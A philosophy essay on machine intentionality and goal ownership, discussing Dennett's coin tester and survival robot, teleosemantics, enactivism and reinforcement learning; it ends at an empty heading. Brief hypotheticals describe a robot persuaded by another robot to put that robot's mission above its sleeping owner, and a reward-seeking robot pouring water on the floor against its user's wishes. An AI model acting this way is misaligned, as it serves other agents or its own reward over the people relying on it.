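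More realistic cases raise the same difficulty. *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that a new trait may help a bacterium survive immediately, although on the selection account the trait has no function until it has been selected over generations. A newly invented gadget has no history of selection either, but may have a clear function.

Degenaar and O'Regan add that robots raise the same issue as the swampman. Whether a robot's abilities came from a designer or from a period of development, they say, we can explain what its using them consists in without knowing their history. Imagine that a factory trains a robot to carry glasses, and that a computer fault elsewhere happens to fill a second robot's memory with exactly the same numbers. Both carry glasses equally well, yet teleosemantics implies that only the trained robot has states about glasses. (An ordinary copy of the trained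 robot would be different, because its numbers come from the original's training, and it could plausibly inherit that history.)

History makes no difference to predicting which robot will drop a glass. But Dretske also asked why a state causes the movement it does. In the trained robot, the state causes the fingers to tighten because it coincided with a slipping glass during training, while in the other robot it does so by accident. Teleosemantics captures this difference, but it doesn't show that the accidental robot is any less skilled. Degenaar and O'Regan write about abilities and conscious experience, not content, so a defender of teleosemantics could agree with them about skill.

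### Direction without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection makes an animal respond to some things and not others, but they deny that it gives the animal's states content. Froese (2014) explains their argument in a review of their book *Radicalizing Enactivism*. The number of rings in a tree's trunk corresponds to its age, so the rings are informative to anyone who knows this. But the connection between rings and age has no content by itself. It isn't a claim that the tree is fifty years old, and it can't be false. Hutto and Myin conclude that nature contains no ready-made content for a brain to pick up and use.

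This challenges Dretske's account at its first step. The bird's visual state correlated with red pellets, which helps explain why that state now causes pecking. Hutto and Myin can accept the whole explanation and point out that it relies only on a correlation. They first suggest that Millikan's consumers would have to create content, since there is none to consume, and then drop the idea of content altogether. They call what remains **teleosemiotics**, a theory of why simple minds are directed at certain features of their surroundings. They write that teleosemantic accounts still "provide adequate tools for making sense of something more modest".

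Directedness is a weaker notion than content because it doesn't depend on how we describe its object. Content can differ between two descriptions of the same things. In Allen's example, every species that has evolved a heart has also evolved kidneys, but someone can believe that he belongs to a species with a heart without believing that he belongs to one with kidneys. If the frog's state is only directed at what passes by, we don't have to choose between "fly", "food" and "small dark thing".

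Hutto and Myin's view also makes it harder to use error as a test of content. A frog that swallows a pellet has failed to do what snapping evolved to do. A heart that beats irregularly has also failed, but it hasn't misrepresented the blood. A history of selection or training can therefore supply a standard of failure without giving a state content that could be true or false. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that the frog's state, unlike the heartbeat, guides a response to something outside the frog, and that the response depends on that thing being there. This difference is real, but Hutto and Myin could describe it as a difference in what the frog is directed at.

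If training can play the role of selection, a trained turntable might be directed at its lamp much as a frog is directed at flies, without either having content. But Hutto and Myin also describe a basic mind as an organism's skilful and *interest-driven* way of dealing with the world. Froese complains that they never explain what an organism or an interest is, or account for an organism's own perspective. Without such an explanation, we can't tell whether a turntable that learned to earn points has an interest in the lamp.

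## The view that no intentionality is original

Hutto and Myin deny that either a frog or a trained turntable has content, while Dennett attributes content to people, frogs and machines alike. He argues that a person's beliefs get their meaning in much the same way as a vending machine's states do, and that this meaning is real even though it is always derived.

In 1985, Dennett brought up a vending machine's coin tester in a discussion with Fodor. Fodor called the example irrelevant because he thought Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, who had assumed Fodor was on his side against Searle. He came to think that Fodor, Searle and Dretske, who disagree about much else, all believe there is always a fact about what a person's thoughts really mean, even if no one can discover it. Dennett denies this, and he counts Millikan as an ally.

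### A coin tester goes to Panama

Dennett calls a coin tester built to accept US quarters a **two-bitser**. A disc of the right weight, thickness, diameter and material puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the device accepts it. In the United States, Q means roughly that a quarter has arrived. A good enough slug, or fake coin, puts the device into Q by the same physical process. As Dennett and Haugeland pointed out, accepting the slug is a mistake only by the standard of the people who make and use the machine.

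American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas issued between 1966 and 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines couldn't tell the two coins apart. Suppose a soft-drink company installs an old two-bitser in Panama. The machine still goes into the same state for the same discs, but now it is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter.

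It is hard to say when the meaning changed. Dennett imagines that the machine's counter stood at 1,435,792 when the machine left the United States. The first quarter-balboa raises the count by one, as another quarter would have. Perhaps this record makes the first acceptance a mistake, a quarter-balboa taken for a quarter. But apart from its history, the machine is no different from one made to order for the Panamanian government. Following Millikan, Dennett says that the answer depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, though the machine's states would start to mean something as soon as people found a use for it.

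Searle could accept all of this, since he already thinks people lend machines their meaning. He would object when Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose someone secretly takes a man to a planet where a different species looks just like our horses. When the man sees one of these animals, he may mistakenly believe it is a horse, or correctly believe it is one of whatever these animals are. Fodor, Searle and Dretske think there must be a fact about which of these he believes. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as nothing inside the two-bitser settles which coin it detects.

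An obvious reply is that the man, unlike the two-bitser, knows what he means. Dennett answers by imagining a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in the local marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show the tribe acetylene, another explosive gas, the tribe calls it glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it covers both gases. Asking the tribe wouldn't help, because they know no chemistry and have never had to choose between the two meanings.

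Dennett seems to be right about "glug", but the example only shows that meaning can be unsettled in borderline cases. If the tribe pointed at a frog and called it glug, they would plainly be wrong. The two-bitser would also be wrong, in either country, to accept a washer of half the right weight. So people and coin testers may both have meanings that are definite only up to a point, but the standard that makes something a mistake could still come from different places. Accepting the washer would stop being a mistake if people started using the machine to collect washers. It is much less obvious that anyone else's plans could make it correct for the tribe to call a frog glug.

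### The robot and its passenger

Dennett's second example is a machine that nobody could call too simple. In his scenario, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and a capsule can keep you in hibernation until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after it for four hundred years. A fixed installation with its own energy supply couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, look for fuel and avoid danger.

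Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete for fuel with robots that carry other sleepers, so you equip it to judge when an alliance would be worthwhile. It sets itself intermediate goals, some of which take a century to achieve. Some may turn out badly for you. For example, another robot might persuade yours to put the other robot's mission first.

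If artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's plans have only the meaning they get from its job of protecting you. Dennett replies that our own position is similar, since organisms are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's description, survival machines for their genes, which can't see danger or plan ahead. The robot may end up working against you, and we also have goals that do nothing for our genes, such as a monk's celibacy. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot originated as a means of someone else's survival, ours is derived for the same reason.

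Someone who is certain that our thoughts have original meaning, and who finds the robot's states similar to them, could instead conclude that the robot's states have original meaning too. Dennett prefers to call both derived, and adds that this does not diminish either. He says a shopping list in your head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper, and that both get their meaning from their role in a larger set of purposes.

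But unlike a paper shopping list, the one in your head can guide your shopping without anyone reading it. The robot's record of where it last found fuel also guides the robot directly while its passenger sleeps. In this respect the robot is more like the shopper than the paper list. This supports Dennett's claim that the robot is like us, but not his claim that both are like a written list.

As a compromise, Dretske proposed that the robot would have no original intentionality when it left the workshop but could acquire some by learning. Dennett objects that learning never reaches a point after which a state's meaning is fixed. He also objects that selection can play the same role as learning. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and presumably without knowing why, but the behaviour clearly serves to remove competitors for food.

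### What a thermostat believes

If no inner fact settles what a state means, we need another account of what makes it true that a person believes something. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. In the **intentional stance**, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, to be a believer is just to be something whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this last way.

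Dennett's view seems to count too many things as believers. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. But an engineer can also predict a simple thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and a brilliant enough physicist from Mars might be able to predict us in the same way. It would be odd if whether we have beliefs depended on how good the observer was at physics.

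Dennett answers that the Martian would miss something real. It might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares by telephone, but it wouldn't understand what had happened unless it also saw that many quite different movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. So Dennett can deny that there are hidden facts about meaning without treating all talk of belief as a figure of speech.

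How much a system believes depends on how it is connected to its surroundings. We might say that a thermostat believes that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, then, it believes only that something or other is too low. Dennett proposes adding to it:

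- an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering;
- an ear, so that someone can tell it how cold the room is;
- enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December;
- the ability to choose a fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs. Eventually we can't imagine it working in any other setting, and we say it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett sees no moment in this process when real representation begins. He places household robots further along the same scale, and people further still.

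The turntable belongs near the bottom, because its number could stand for the position of a float in a tank just as well as for the direction of a lamp. A household robot's state for a glass has to fit what the camera sees, how the fingers slip, what the arm lifts and what people say when they ask for a drink, and few things other than a glass would fit all of these. Likewise, if we gave the two-bitser a camera that could read the designs on coins, it would reject quarter-balboas in Panama, and we would have more reason to call it a quarter detector even there. The more complicated a device becomes, the more its organisation limits what its states could mean. Dennett accepts this but says that, in principle, the organisation never dictates a single interpretation.

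Dennett's scale is less helpful for identifying error. The thermostat whose sensor reads 10 degrees too low holds the room at 30 when its dial is set to 20. We can say either that it wants the room at 20 and falsely believes that it has succeeded, or that it wants the room at 30 and correctly believes that it has succeeded. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, and Dennett holds that there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is correct.

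With the richer thermostat, the two descriptions can lead to different predictions. If it detects people sweating and complaining and then turns the heating down, we have evidence that it wanted a comfortable room and had been wrong about the temperature. Adding sensors and responses therefore gives an interpreter better grounds for saying that a machine has made a mistake. Dennett's opponents would ask whether the interpreter has then discovered the machine's own standard or only inferred the designer's from more evidence.

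### Can selection lend meaning?

Dennett points out an awkwardness in his own argument. A road sign gets its meaning from people, who have thoughts, but if our thoughts get their meaning from genes, they get it from things that have meaning only metaphorically, as when we call a lawn thirsty.

Dennett answers that the real source is natural selection and not the genes, which merely benefit from it. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it favours things for some of their effects and not others. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, although the same hearts did both. So we can't swap "pumped" for "thumped" in the explanation, even though the two words pick out the same organs. Chisholm thought that this kind of failure of substitution marked sentences about the mind, and Dennett takes it as a reason to credit selection with a kind of intentionality.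 He also gives the example of an enzyme that corrects errors when a cell makes proteins. He says that the enzyme evolved because they were errors, even though it doesn't know that they are.

This isn't a very good reason, because ordinary causal explanations also cite some features of a thing and leave out others, whether or not a mind is involved. A bridge may collapse because a lorry is heavy and not because it is red, though the same lorry is both, and nobody would conclude that the collapse was about the lorry's weight.

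Natural selection might still produce meaning without having any, just as the sun causes sunburn without being sunburnt. Selection isn't anyone, so meaning produced this way isn't borrowed from anyone, and it counts as original by the usual definition, as the toad's did. Dennett himself remarks that if any intentionality deserves to be called original, it is natural selection's. Much of the disagreement over whether our own intentionality is derived is therefore about how to use the word "derived".

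Adams and Aizawa (2006), in *Defending Non-Derived Content*, find four claims in a related essay by Dennett, "The Myth of Original Intentionality":

1. People's intentionality is not original.
2. Whatever intentionality people have, they have borrowed.
3. The original and derived kinds do not really differ.
4. Nothing at all has the original kind.

They argue that Dennett establishes none of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The claims also don't fit together well. If the third is true, the second no longer describes anything distinctive about humans. The fourth makes the second hard to understand, because borrowed meaning has to come from somewhere, and he traces it back to selection, which didn't borrow meaning from anything. The comparison with the survival robot supports at most the first two claims, and only if selection can fill the designer's role.

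Adams and Aizawa give a good reason to doubt that genes can be the user either. Even if our development gives us some innate knowledge, they say, it doesn't represent anything *for* the genes, because the genes don't use it. By contrast, a driver uses a road sign, and the sleeper at least had plans for the robot before he went to sleep. They also consider the possibility that thoughts get their content from language, the reverse of the usual view. Language would then have original content, so Dennett would still be wrong to say that nothing does.

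Explaining how thoughts get such content is a separate problem, and Menary (2010) complains in *The holy grail of cognitivism* that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of it. He also reports that they accept that derived and underived content differ only in how a state gets them, and he concludes that the distinction isn't important for the study of cognition. That is close to Dennett's view that borrowed meaning is no less real. But the distinction matters to the debate about controllers, because how a state gets its content can determine whether it would keep that content if people forgot about it.

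It is unclear how much weight Dennett gives to history. He holds that whether the two-bitser's first acceptance in Panama was correct depended on why someone had sent it there. Yet he also says that we can usually judge a thing's function more reliably from what it does well than from the history of its design. Levin and Dennett (2020), in *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas*, go further. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) quotes, they call the materials and "backstory" of an agent's construction irrelevant and say that the scale of its goals matters instead. If they are right, it can hardly matter much that selection built us and engineers built the robot. But then it is also unclear why our history should make our intentionality *derived*.

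Beisecker (2006), in *Dennett's Overlooked Originality*, thinks that Dennett dismisses original intentionality too quickly. He proposes using the idea to distinguish grades of mentality, within a theory close to Dennett's in spirit. For example, the two-bitser never finds out that it has accepted a slug, whereas a shopkeeper who takes a fake coin may learn of it at the bank and look more carefully next time. Dennett could treat the ability to discover one's mistakes as a higher grade without supposing that anything magical happens when a system acquires it. This would restore a useful distinction between the shopkeeper and the two-bitser, but it wouldn't show where a system's standard comes from, because an engineer could also build a machine that checks its coins against the bank's records.

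### Reverse engineering and autonomy

Dennett's parallel requires organisms to be artefacts of a kind, and Thompson rejects this. Dennett's *Shall we tango?* (2011) is a commentary on Thompson's book *Mind in Life*. In his answer, *Reply to Commentaries* (2011), Thompson agrees that we can take the design stance towards organisms. Biologists often learn something by reverse engineering, that is, by looking at a part and working out what it would be good for. But he says that inferring from this that an organism is an artefact confuses a way of looking at organisms with the organisms themselves, and overlooks the fact that they produce and maintain themselves.

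The survival robot's builder could replace its passenger with a sack of potatoes, and every part of the machine would work as before. A living body's genes aren't passengers in this sense. Thompson points out that DNA and the rest of a cell produce and depend on each other, unlike a computer's software and hardware. If he is right, the cell contains no separate owner whose survival the other parts serve. Dennett could reply that he was comparing where the two systems' purposes came from, not how their parts hold together. But that reply again relies on selection as a source of purposes.

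Thompson concedes a point that brings him closer to Dennett than either suggests. He quotes his own book as saying that what counts as the system, and therefore whether it is autonomous, depends on our interests and the context. He says we can always regard a system as controlled from outside, but we may then miss observable patterns that come from its internal dynamics. Dennett says much the same about the Martian, who could do without the intentional stance but would miss a real pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour. Thompson could insist that once we have chosen a system, whether it produces itself isn't up to us, but Dennett could say the same about whether the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

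Dennett and Thompson disagree about which pattern makes something an agent. Dennett's examples of agents include error-correcting enzymes and the motor proteins that carry loads along fibres inside a cell. Thompson replies that if causally orchestrated behaviour is enough, the planets are agents because they go round the sun. He thinks an agent must maintain its own organisation, be the active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and generate the norms for those interactions. He says that bacteria that swim towards food meet these conditions but proteins don't.

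Dennett can exclude the planets as he excluded the lectern, since saying that the earth wants to circle the sun predicts nothing that astronomers didn't already know. A missile's guidance system is harder for him to exclude, because someone who knows nothing about its circuits can predict that the missile will turn when the aircraft turns by supposing that it wants to hit the aircraft and can see where it is. On Dennett's view, the missile is a very limited believer, a little above the thermostat. Thompson would still say that an observer merely attributes these states to it.

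Thompson agrees that designers could in principle build AI systems that explore the world and devise their own categories, as long as the systems are autonomous in his sense. The survival robot comes closer to this than the missile, because it has to find fuel and avoid danger for four hundred years. But if it stood still, its passenger would die long before its steel frame fell apart.

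## Whether a goal set by a designer can be the system's own

In Dennett's thought experiment, the sleeper gives the survival robot its mission, and four hundred years later the robot is still pursuing it through plans and alliances the sleeper never foresaw. Some philosophers would say the mission still belongs to the sleeper, who chose it. Others would say its origin no longer matters if the mission now governs what the robot does.

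### A track that others laid

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, seem to take the first side. They compare a system that has "no say" in its own organisation to something that can only run along a track laid by others. To have a say, the system must rebuild itself through its own activity, as a cell does. Learning isn't enough, because the turntable that followed a lamp learned which command to give but can't change the rule that awards the points, which an engineer wrote. Di Paolo and Iizuka call such goals "extrinsic".

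They leave open the possibility of building an autonomous machine, but they think the designer would have to supply the right materials and conditions for a system to form and maintain itself, rather than specify a finished system.

Degenaar and O'Regan quote the remark about the track and contrast it with a "more deflationary" view, on which all that matters is what a system can do and tends to do now. They say one might then argue that a system's aims can be its own even if evolution, its upbringing or a designer fully determined them. They don't commit to this argument, but it has some appeal. If a woman is honest because her parents raised her to be, we don't say that the honesty is really theirs.

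The view keeps the condition for Degenaar and O'Regan's weaker sense of autonomy. A system's present surroundings must not fully determine its behaviour, and adding random noise isn't enough to meet this condition. The survival robot easily meets it, because its behaviour today depends on plans it made decades ago. But it doesn't rebuild itself, so Di Paolo and Iizuka would say it is still on the sleeper's track.

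### Marking one's own work

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate the question of whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from the question of where the standard for that evaluation comes from. A pupil who marks her own test with the teacher's answer key is evaluating herself, but by the teacher's standard. They ask both questions about the main kinds of AI system. A household robot that has to carry a full glass from the kitchen to the table can serve as an example.

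In supervised learning, the robot copies recordings of the correct movements, so the standard comes from the people who made the recordings. The robot itself evaluates nothing. If it spills the water, it can't register the failure unless someone supplies another correct answer.

Whoever writes the goal description for a planning program, such as "the glass is on the table", sets the standard for success. The program looks for actions that would make the description true. It can check whether the description is true, but the result is usually only yes or no, so it has no measure of how well it is doing when the glass is halfway across the room.

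Feedback control provides that measure. If the glass tilts by 4 degrees and then by 2, the robot registers an improvement. But it measures only its current distance from the target, and a person chose that target.

In reinforcement learning, the robot can also evaluate what its behaviour leads to later. Suppose it earns 1 point for delivering a full glass. It succeeds on 6 trips out of 10 if it crosses a rug, and on 9 out of 10 if it goes round it. After enough trips, its estimates for the two routes approach 0.6 and 0.9, so it goes round. A control loop that only keeps the glass level would not favour either route, because the glass is equally level at the point where they divide. Rafiee and Sutton regard evaluating later results as a significant shift, but the standard is still external because it comes from the reward function.

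Researchers have tried to loosen this dependence with **intrinsic motivation**, in which the system generates its own rewards, often for getting better at predicting or controlling things. For example, the robot might predict how high the water will slosh when it stops. If its predictions are off by 8 millimetres at first and by 3 after practice, it earns 5 points for the improvement. Once its predictions stop improving, it earns nothing and tries something else. That could include pouring water on the floor, if it can still get better at predicting splashes.

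Pouring water on the floor counts as a success for a robot that earns points for better predictions, even though its user considers it a failure. But an engineer chose that scoring rule, so the robot has only exchanged one person's standard for another's. Rafiee and Sutton accept that such methods make standards less rigid, but they conclude that no AI yet has norms that arise from its own organisation.

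Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a robot needs some objective before it will do anything, even learn, so someone has to program one in. The robot can't later get rid of this objective, because it guides everything the robot learns. But a newborn baby also has to want milk before it can learn how to get any, and it didn't choose that want, just as Dretske's bird didn't choose what tastes good.

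### Hunger, a made-to-order bacterium and a dial

The baby's case suggests that "where the standard comes from" can mean more than one thing. Hunger came from evolution, which is outside the baby, but it also arises from the baby's own organisation, because the body that needs food produces the hunger. Three cases help to separate these meanings: a person's inherited hunger, a bacterium that a laboratory assembles from chemicals because an oil company ordered something to eat spilled oil, and a thermostat with a dial.

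| | Where the goal came from | Can someone change it from outside? | What failure costs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's hunger | Evolution | Partly, for example with a drug that dulls the appetite | She weakens and eventually dies |
| The made-to-order bacterium | A laboratory, on a company's instructions | Only by altering the bacterium | It starves |
| The thermostat | An engineer and whoever last turned the dial | Yes, in a second | Nothing |

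Almost everyone would say that a person's hunger is their own and that a thermostat's set point is not the thermostat's own. A bacterium is harder to classify because its goal, like the thermostat's, came from outside it, but it can die if it fails to meet that goal, as a person can.

The person's hunger shows that a goal can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. Someone who thinks that origin matters could again point out that evolution has no purposes, and say that a goal belongs to someone else only if another agent intended it. This would exclude the bacterium. But suppose that the laboratory's bacterium turns out to be exactly like one that evolved beside a natural oil seep. Both swim towards oil and both starve without it. It would be strange if only one of them had a goal of its own. Likewise, if parents chose an embryo because its genes promised a hearty appetite,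 the child's hunger would still be hers. (Teleosemantics would deny that the assembled bacterium's states had any content at first, as it does with the swampman. But the reason would be that the bacterium had no history of selection or learning, not that a company ordered it.)

The amount of work a designer did isn't a good guide to whether a goal is the system's own either. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, who used artificial evolution to develop a controller for a small robot that had to find a place it couldn't see from a distance. A light stood next to the place in half the trials and far from it in the other half. The robot could find out early on which arrangement it was in, and then use the light to find the place. When the researchers rewarded only success, evolution settled on a fixed habit, such as always going left, which worked half the time.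 They then interfered more, giving extra rewards in the early generations for approaching the light and later withdrawing them. This produced robots that worked out more for themselves, because they could learn how the light was related to the place.

### Ann, Beth and the brainwashers

Hakli and Mäkelä make the best case that a goal's origin matters. They use a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two equally talented colleagues. Ann does philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth values many other things more, and has thought carefully about why. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann and remove any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her values when she reflects on them, just as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now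 alike in every relevant respect.

Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that engineering a robot is more like brainwashing Beth than like bringing up Ann. Even if the robot were conscious, had emotions and could reflect on its values, they think it wouldn't be morally responsible for what it did, because of how it acquired these capacities.

Beth had values for the brainwashers to remove, whereas the robot had none before its engineers programmed it. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with Mele's account, which says, roughly, that a person doesn't hold a value authentically if she can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. Mele applies this even to values that an agent has from its creation, and he says that the source of the compulsion needn't be another agent.

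This last point makes the account a poor test of whose goal something is. We can't get rid of hunger and didn't arrange to have it, so by Mele's account we don't seem to hold it authentically. That may be the right result for moral responsibility, since we don't blame people for being hungry. But a person's hunger is still her own. So even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about what a robot could be blamed for, the robot might have goals of its own.

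On a stricter view, a system owns only the goals it has chosen. *Fully Autonomous AI* describes autonomy in the philosopher's sense as deciding for oneself what one's goal will be. The usual view, which the paper disputes, is that an artificial agent can't do this rationally, because changing its final goal would be a bad way to achieve that goal. Whoever is right, hunger is again an example of how one can have a goal without choosing it.

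### Moving the dial inside

How easily a thermostat's set point can be changed doesn't seem to determine whether it is the thermostat's own. If we glue the dial in place at 20, the set point becomes much harder to change but doesn't seem to belong to the thermostat any more than before. If we instead add a small motor that turns the dial back to 20 whenever someone moves it, the thermostat will restore its set point, but only because an engineer has given it a second one, for the position of the dial. A person's appetite can also be changed from outside, by a drug that dulls it, but this doesn't show that the appetite wasn't hers.

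Di Paolo and Iizuka test a related idea, that a goal becomes the system's own if the system sets it. They describe a simulated agent that moves left and right beneath falling shapes. An outside signal sets the agent's goal. If the signal is 0, the agent catches circles and avoids diamonds, and if it is 1, the agent does the reverse. The best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

Di Paolo and Iizuka then connected the signal to a small circuit that switches back and forth in a regular rhythm. When a shape comes into view, the circuit settles on 0 or 1, depending on where it is in its cycle. The agent now catches some circles and avoids others, and an observer might call it capricious. In a sense the agent instructs itself, but it would behave the same way if the circuit were in another room and connected by remote control. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that replacing a human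 controller with a component that gives the orders doesn't make the system self-determining.

This argument is persuasive about the circuit, but a similar one might imply that a person's hunger isn't her own. If surgeons could move the part of her brain that regulates hunger into another room and keep it connected by radio, she would presumably still be hungry, and the hunger would still be hers. Di Paolo and Iizuka need to add that this part of the brain depends on the body it regulates and helps to keep that body alive, whereas the agent's circuit and the rest of the agent could do without each other.

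They prefer another experiment, in which a simulated wheeled robot had to choose between two lights. Its artificial nerve cells had two ranges of stable activity, one for each light. Whenever their activity left these ranges, the connections between the cells changed until it returned. In a series of 100 trials, with the lights in new positions each time, the robot went to light B for about the first 25, to light A for about the next 35, and then switched again. In the middle of such a run, it ignored the other light even when that light was directly in front of it. Close to a switch, its choice depended on where the lights were.

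No component of this robot stores its current preference, so there is no setting that could be moved outside the robot. Its resistance to outside influence also rises and falls, which Di Paolo and Iizuka count in its favour. They compare robots that never leave their targets to moths around a flame, and call the behaviour almost pathological. But they don't consider the robot fully autonomous. Its designers fixed the two ranges more or less arbitrarily, and the lights matter to it only because the designers selected robots that approached them.

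A better version of the idea is that a system resists goals that don't *fit* it. Degenaar and O'Regan remark that the more autonomous we are, the less others can manipulate us into pursuing such goals. This explains why Beth's case is disturbing, since her new values conflicted with everything she had cared about. A thermostat has no other goals, so a set point of 5 degrees suits it as well as one of 20. But a goal's fit with a system's other goals can't explain how the system came to own any of them.

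### What failure costs

If a thermostat fails to heat a room, its owner shivers but the thermostat is unharmed, whereas the bacterium starves if it fails to find oil. If a lorry spills syrup on the polluted beach and the bacteria eat that instead of the oil, the company's project fails but the bacteria thrive. So the bacterium seems to have a standard of its own, different from the company's, even though the company ordered every part of it. The household robot also departs from its user's standard when it pours water on the floor to improve its predictions, but it gains nothing that it needs.

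*Autonomy* (2007) summarises the work of Pim Haselager, who also ties the ownership of goals to a system's success or failure. He thinks a system can own a goal that it isn't free to ignore, if the goal arises from the continuing effort of its body and control system to keep themselves stable. By this test, a robot that regulates its own energy has at least one goal of its own. The test works for hunger, but it is less clear that a flat battery harms a robot, since someone can recharge the robot a year later and it will work as well as before.

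A designer can also arrange what a system loses by failing. Degenaar and O'Regan's imaginary living guidance system, for example, loses its food if it loses track of the aircraft, but only because engineers arranged it that way. A prisoner who has to break stones to earn his meals is in the same position. Eating is his own goal, and breaking stones is his goal only as a means to it. We could likewise say that eating is the guidance system's own goal and tracking aircraft is a means to it. Its engineers can make it track aircraft in order to eat, but they didn't have to make eating matter to it.

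Goals are harder to explain when failing at them does the system no harm of this kind. A woman who gives up on a crossword loses nothing that her body needs, but finishing it was still her goal. Enactive theorists can appeal to networks of habits, as Netland does with the smoker, and say that the woman has failed as a solver of crosswords. A more modest reply is that failure must do this kind of harm for only some of a system's goals, and that the others can grow out of those. Di Paolo and Iizuka could accept either reply, since they expect self-sustaining patterns at levels above metabolism.

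### What each position needs

Di Paolo and Iizuka need the claim that the system now maintains itself and would fall apart if it stopped. Adaptivity would then let it act on its need to maintain itself. Despite the image of the track, they don't need to claim that a goal set by a designer can never be the system's own. If they did, they would have to deny that the bacterium owns its goal, and they couldn't recommend designing the conditions in which an autonomous system forms.

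Rafiee and Sutton's conclusion about AI also has to rest on what failure does to the system. They often object that its standards are imposed from outside, but that objection would disqualify hunger too. Their better point is that a reinforcement learner's reward has no connection with keeping the learner in existence. Only Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on where a goal comes from, and it is an argument about responsibility.

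On the deflationary view, neither origin nor cost can be decisive. The view easily explains the crossword, because the woman keeps returning to it through the afternoon, whatever else is going on. But its condition is easy to meet. A thermostat with a timer could be set to 20 degrees by day and 15 by night. In a room at 18 degrees, it turns the heating on at noon and leaves it off at midnight, so the temperature alone doesn't determine what it does, and the difference is systematic and depends on the device. Degenaar and O'Regan allow for further criteria, but they don't say which ones would exclude the timer without bringing back origin or cost.

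## Whether a machine could generate its own norms without being alive

A woman who gives up on a crossword fails by a standard that has little to do with keeping her body alive. The same can be true of drinking. If a drug makes her thirsty when her body needs no water, and she knocks over the glass she reaches for, she has still failed at something. If psychiatrists are right that some patients have two personalities, one metabolism can even support two sets of aims.

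Still, everything we know to have aims is alive. Perhaps only living things can have aims, or perhaps they just happen to be the only things that have developed them so far. An enactive theorist who wants to exclude all lifeless robots needs the first claim. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, allow for the second. On their account, a system can generate its own identity at many levels besides metabolism, and some enactive theorists, including those Netland follows, think habits are one such level.

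### Habits that need exercise

Imagine that a household robot carries glasses to the table once a day and can pass the sofa on the left or the right. It went left on its first few trips by chance. A number in its memory, s, records the strength of this habit. Every day s shrinks to four fifths of its value, and a trip on the left adds 1:

s(next day) = 0.8·s + 1 after a trip on the left

s(next day) = 0.8·s after any other day

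The robot goes left whenever s is above 2 and the way is clear, and otherwise goes right. If it goes left every day, s settles at 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. If someone then leaves a box blocking the left, s drops to about 2.05 after four days. If the box is removed at that point, the robot returns to its old route and s climbs back towards 5. If the box stays for a fifth day, s drops to about 1.64 and the robot never goes left again, even after the box is gone.

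The habit's strength leads the robot to exercise it, which keeps the habit strong. A habit in this sense is a pattern of sensing and moving that persists only because exercising it maintains whatever produces it. It can survive some interruptions and changes of surroundings but not others, and these limits resemble those within which a cell can live. An engineer chose the numbers that make five days with a box too many for this robot, but nobody chose that result directly.

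A single habit that keeps itself going is a weak basis for norms, since a candle flame also keeps itself going, and so does a nervous tic that a person may badly want to lose. The proposal therefore concerns a whole network of habits, which William James called a bundle. Some habits compete, like going left and going right, and others depend on one another, as clearing a table depends on being able to grip a glass. According to the proposal, a system is an agent with norms of its own once it regulates what it does mainly to preserve the bundle, so that it can go on behaving coherently. The tic then counts as a failure if it disrupts the person's other habits. A person who puts on goggles that invert the image also fails in this way, because their long-practised habits of looking and reaching no longer fit together. Barandiaran and Rama look for error in this kind of incoordination, and they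 think purposeful behaviour consists in managing such tensions. They offer their account as an alternative to explaining purposes by evolutionary selection.

A network of habits improves on a single habit because the other habits supply a standard by which one habit can be wrong, without an owner having to set it. But coherence is a rather undemanding standard. If a man has arranged his work, friendships and evenings around drinking, his habits may support one another well, and by their standard the doctor who tells him to stop is a threat. We can still say that he is harming himself, because drinking damages his liver and the needs of his living body supply a second set of norms. The household robot has no second set of norms by which its habits could be bad for it.

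### Movement as part of the network

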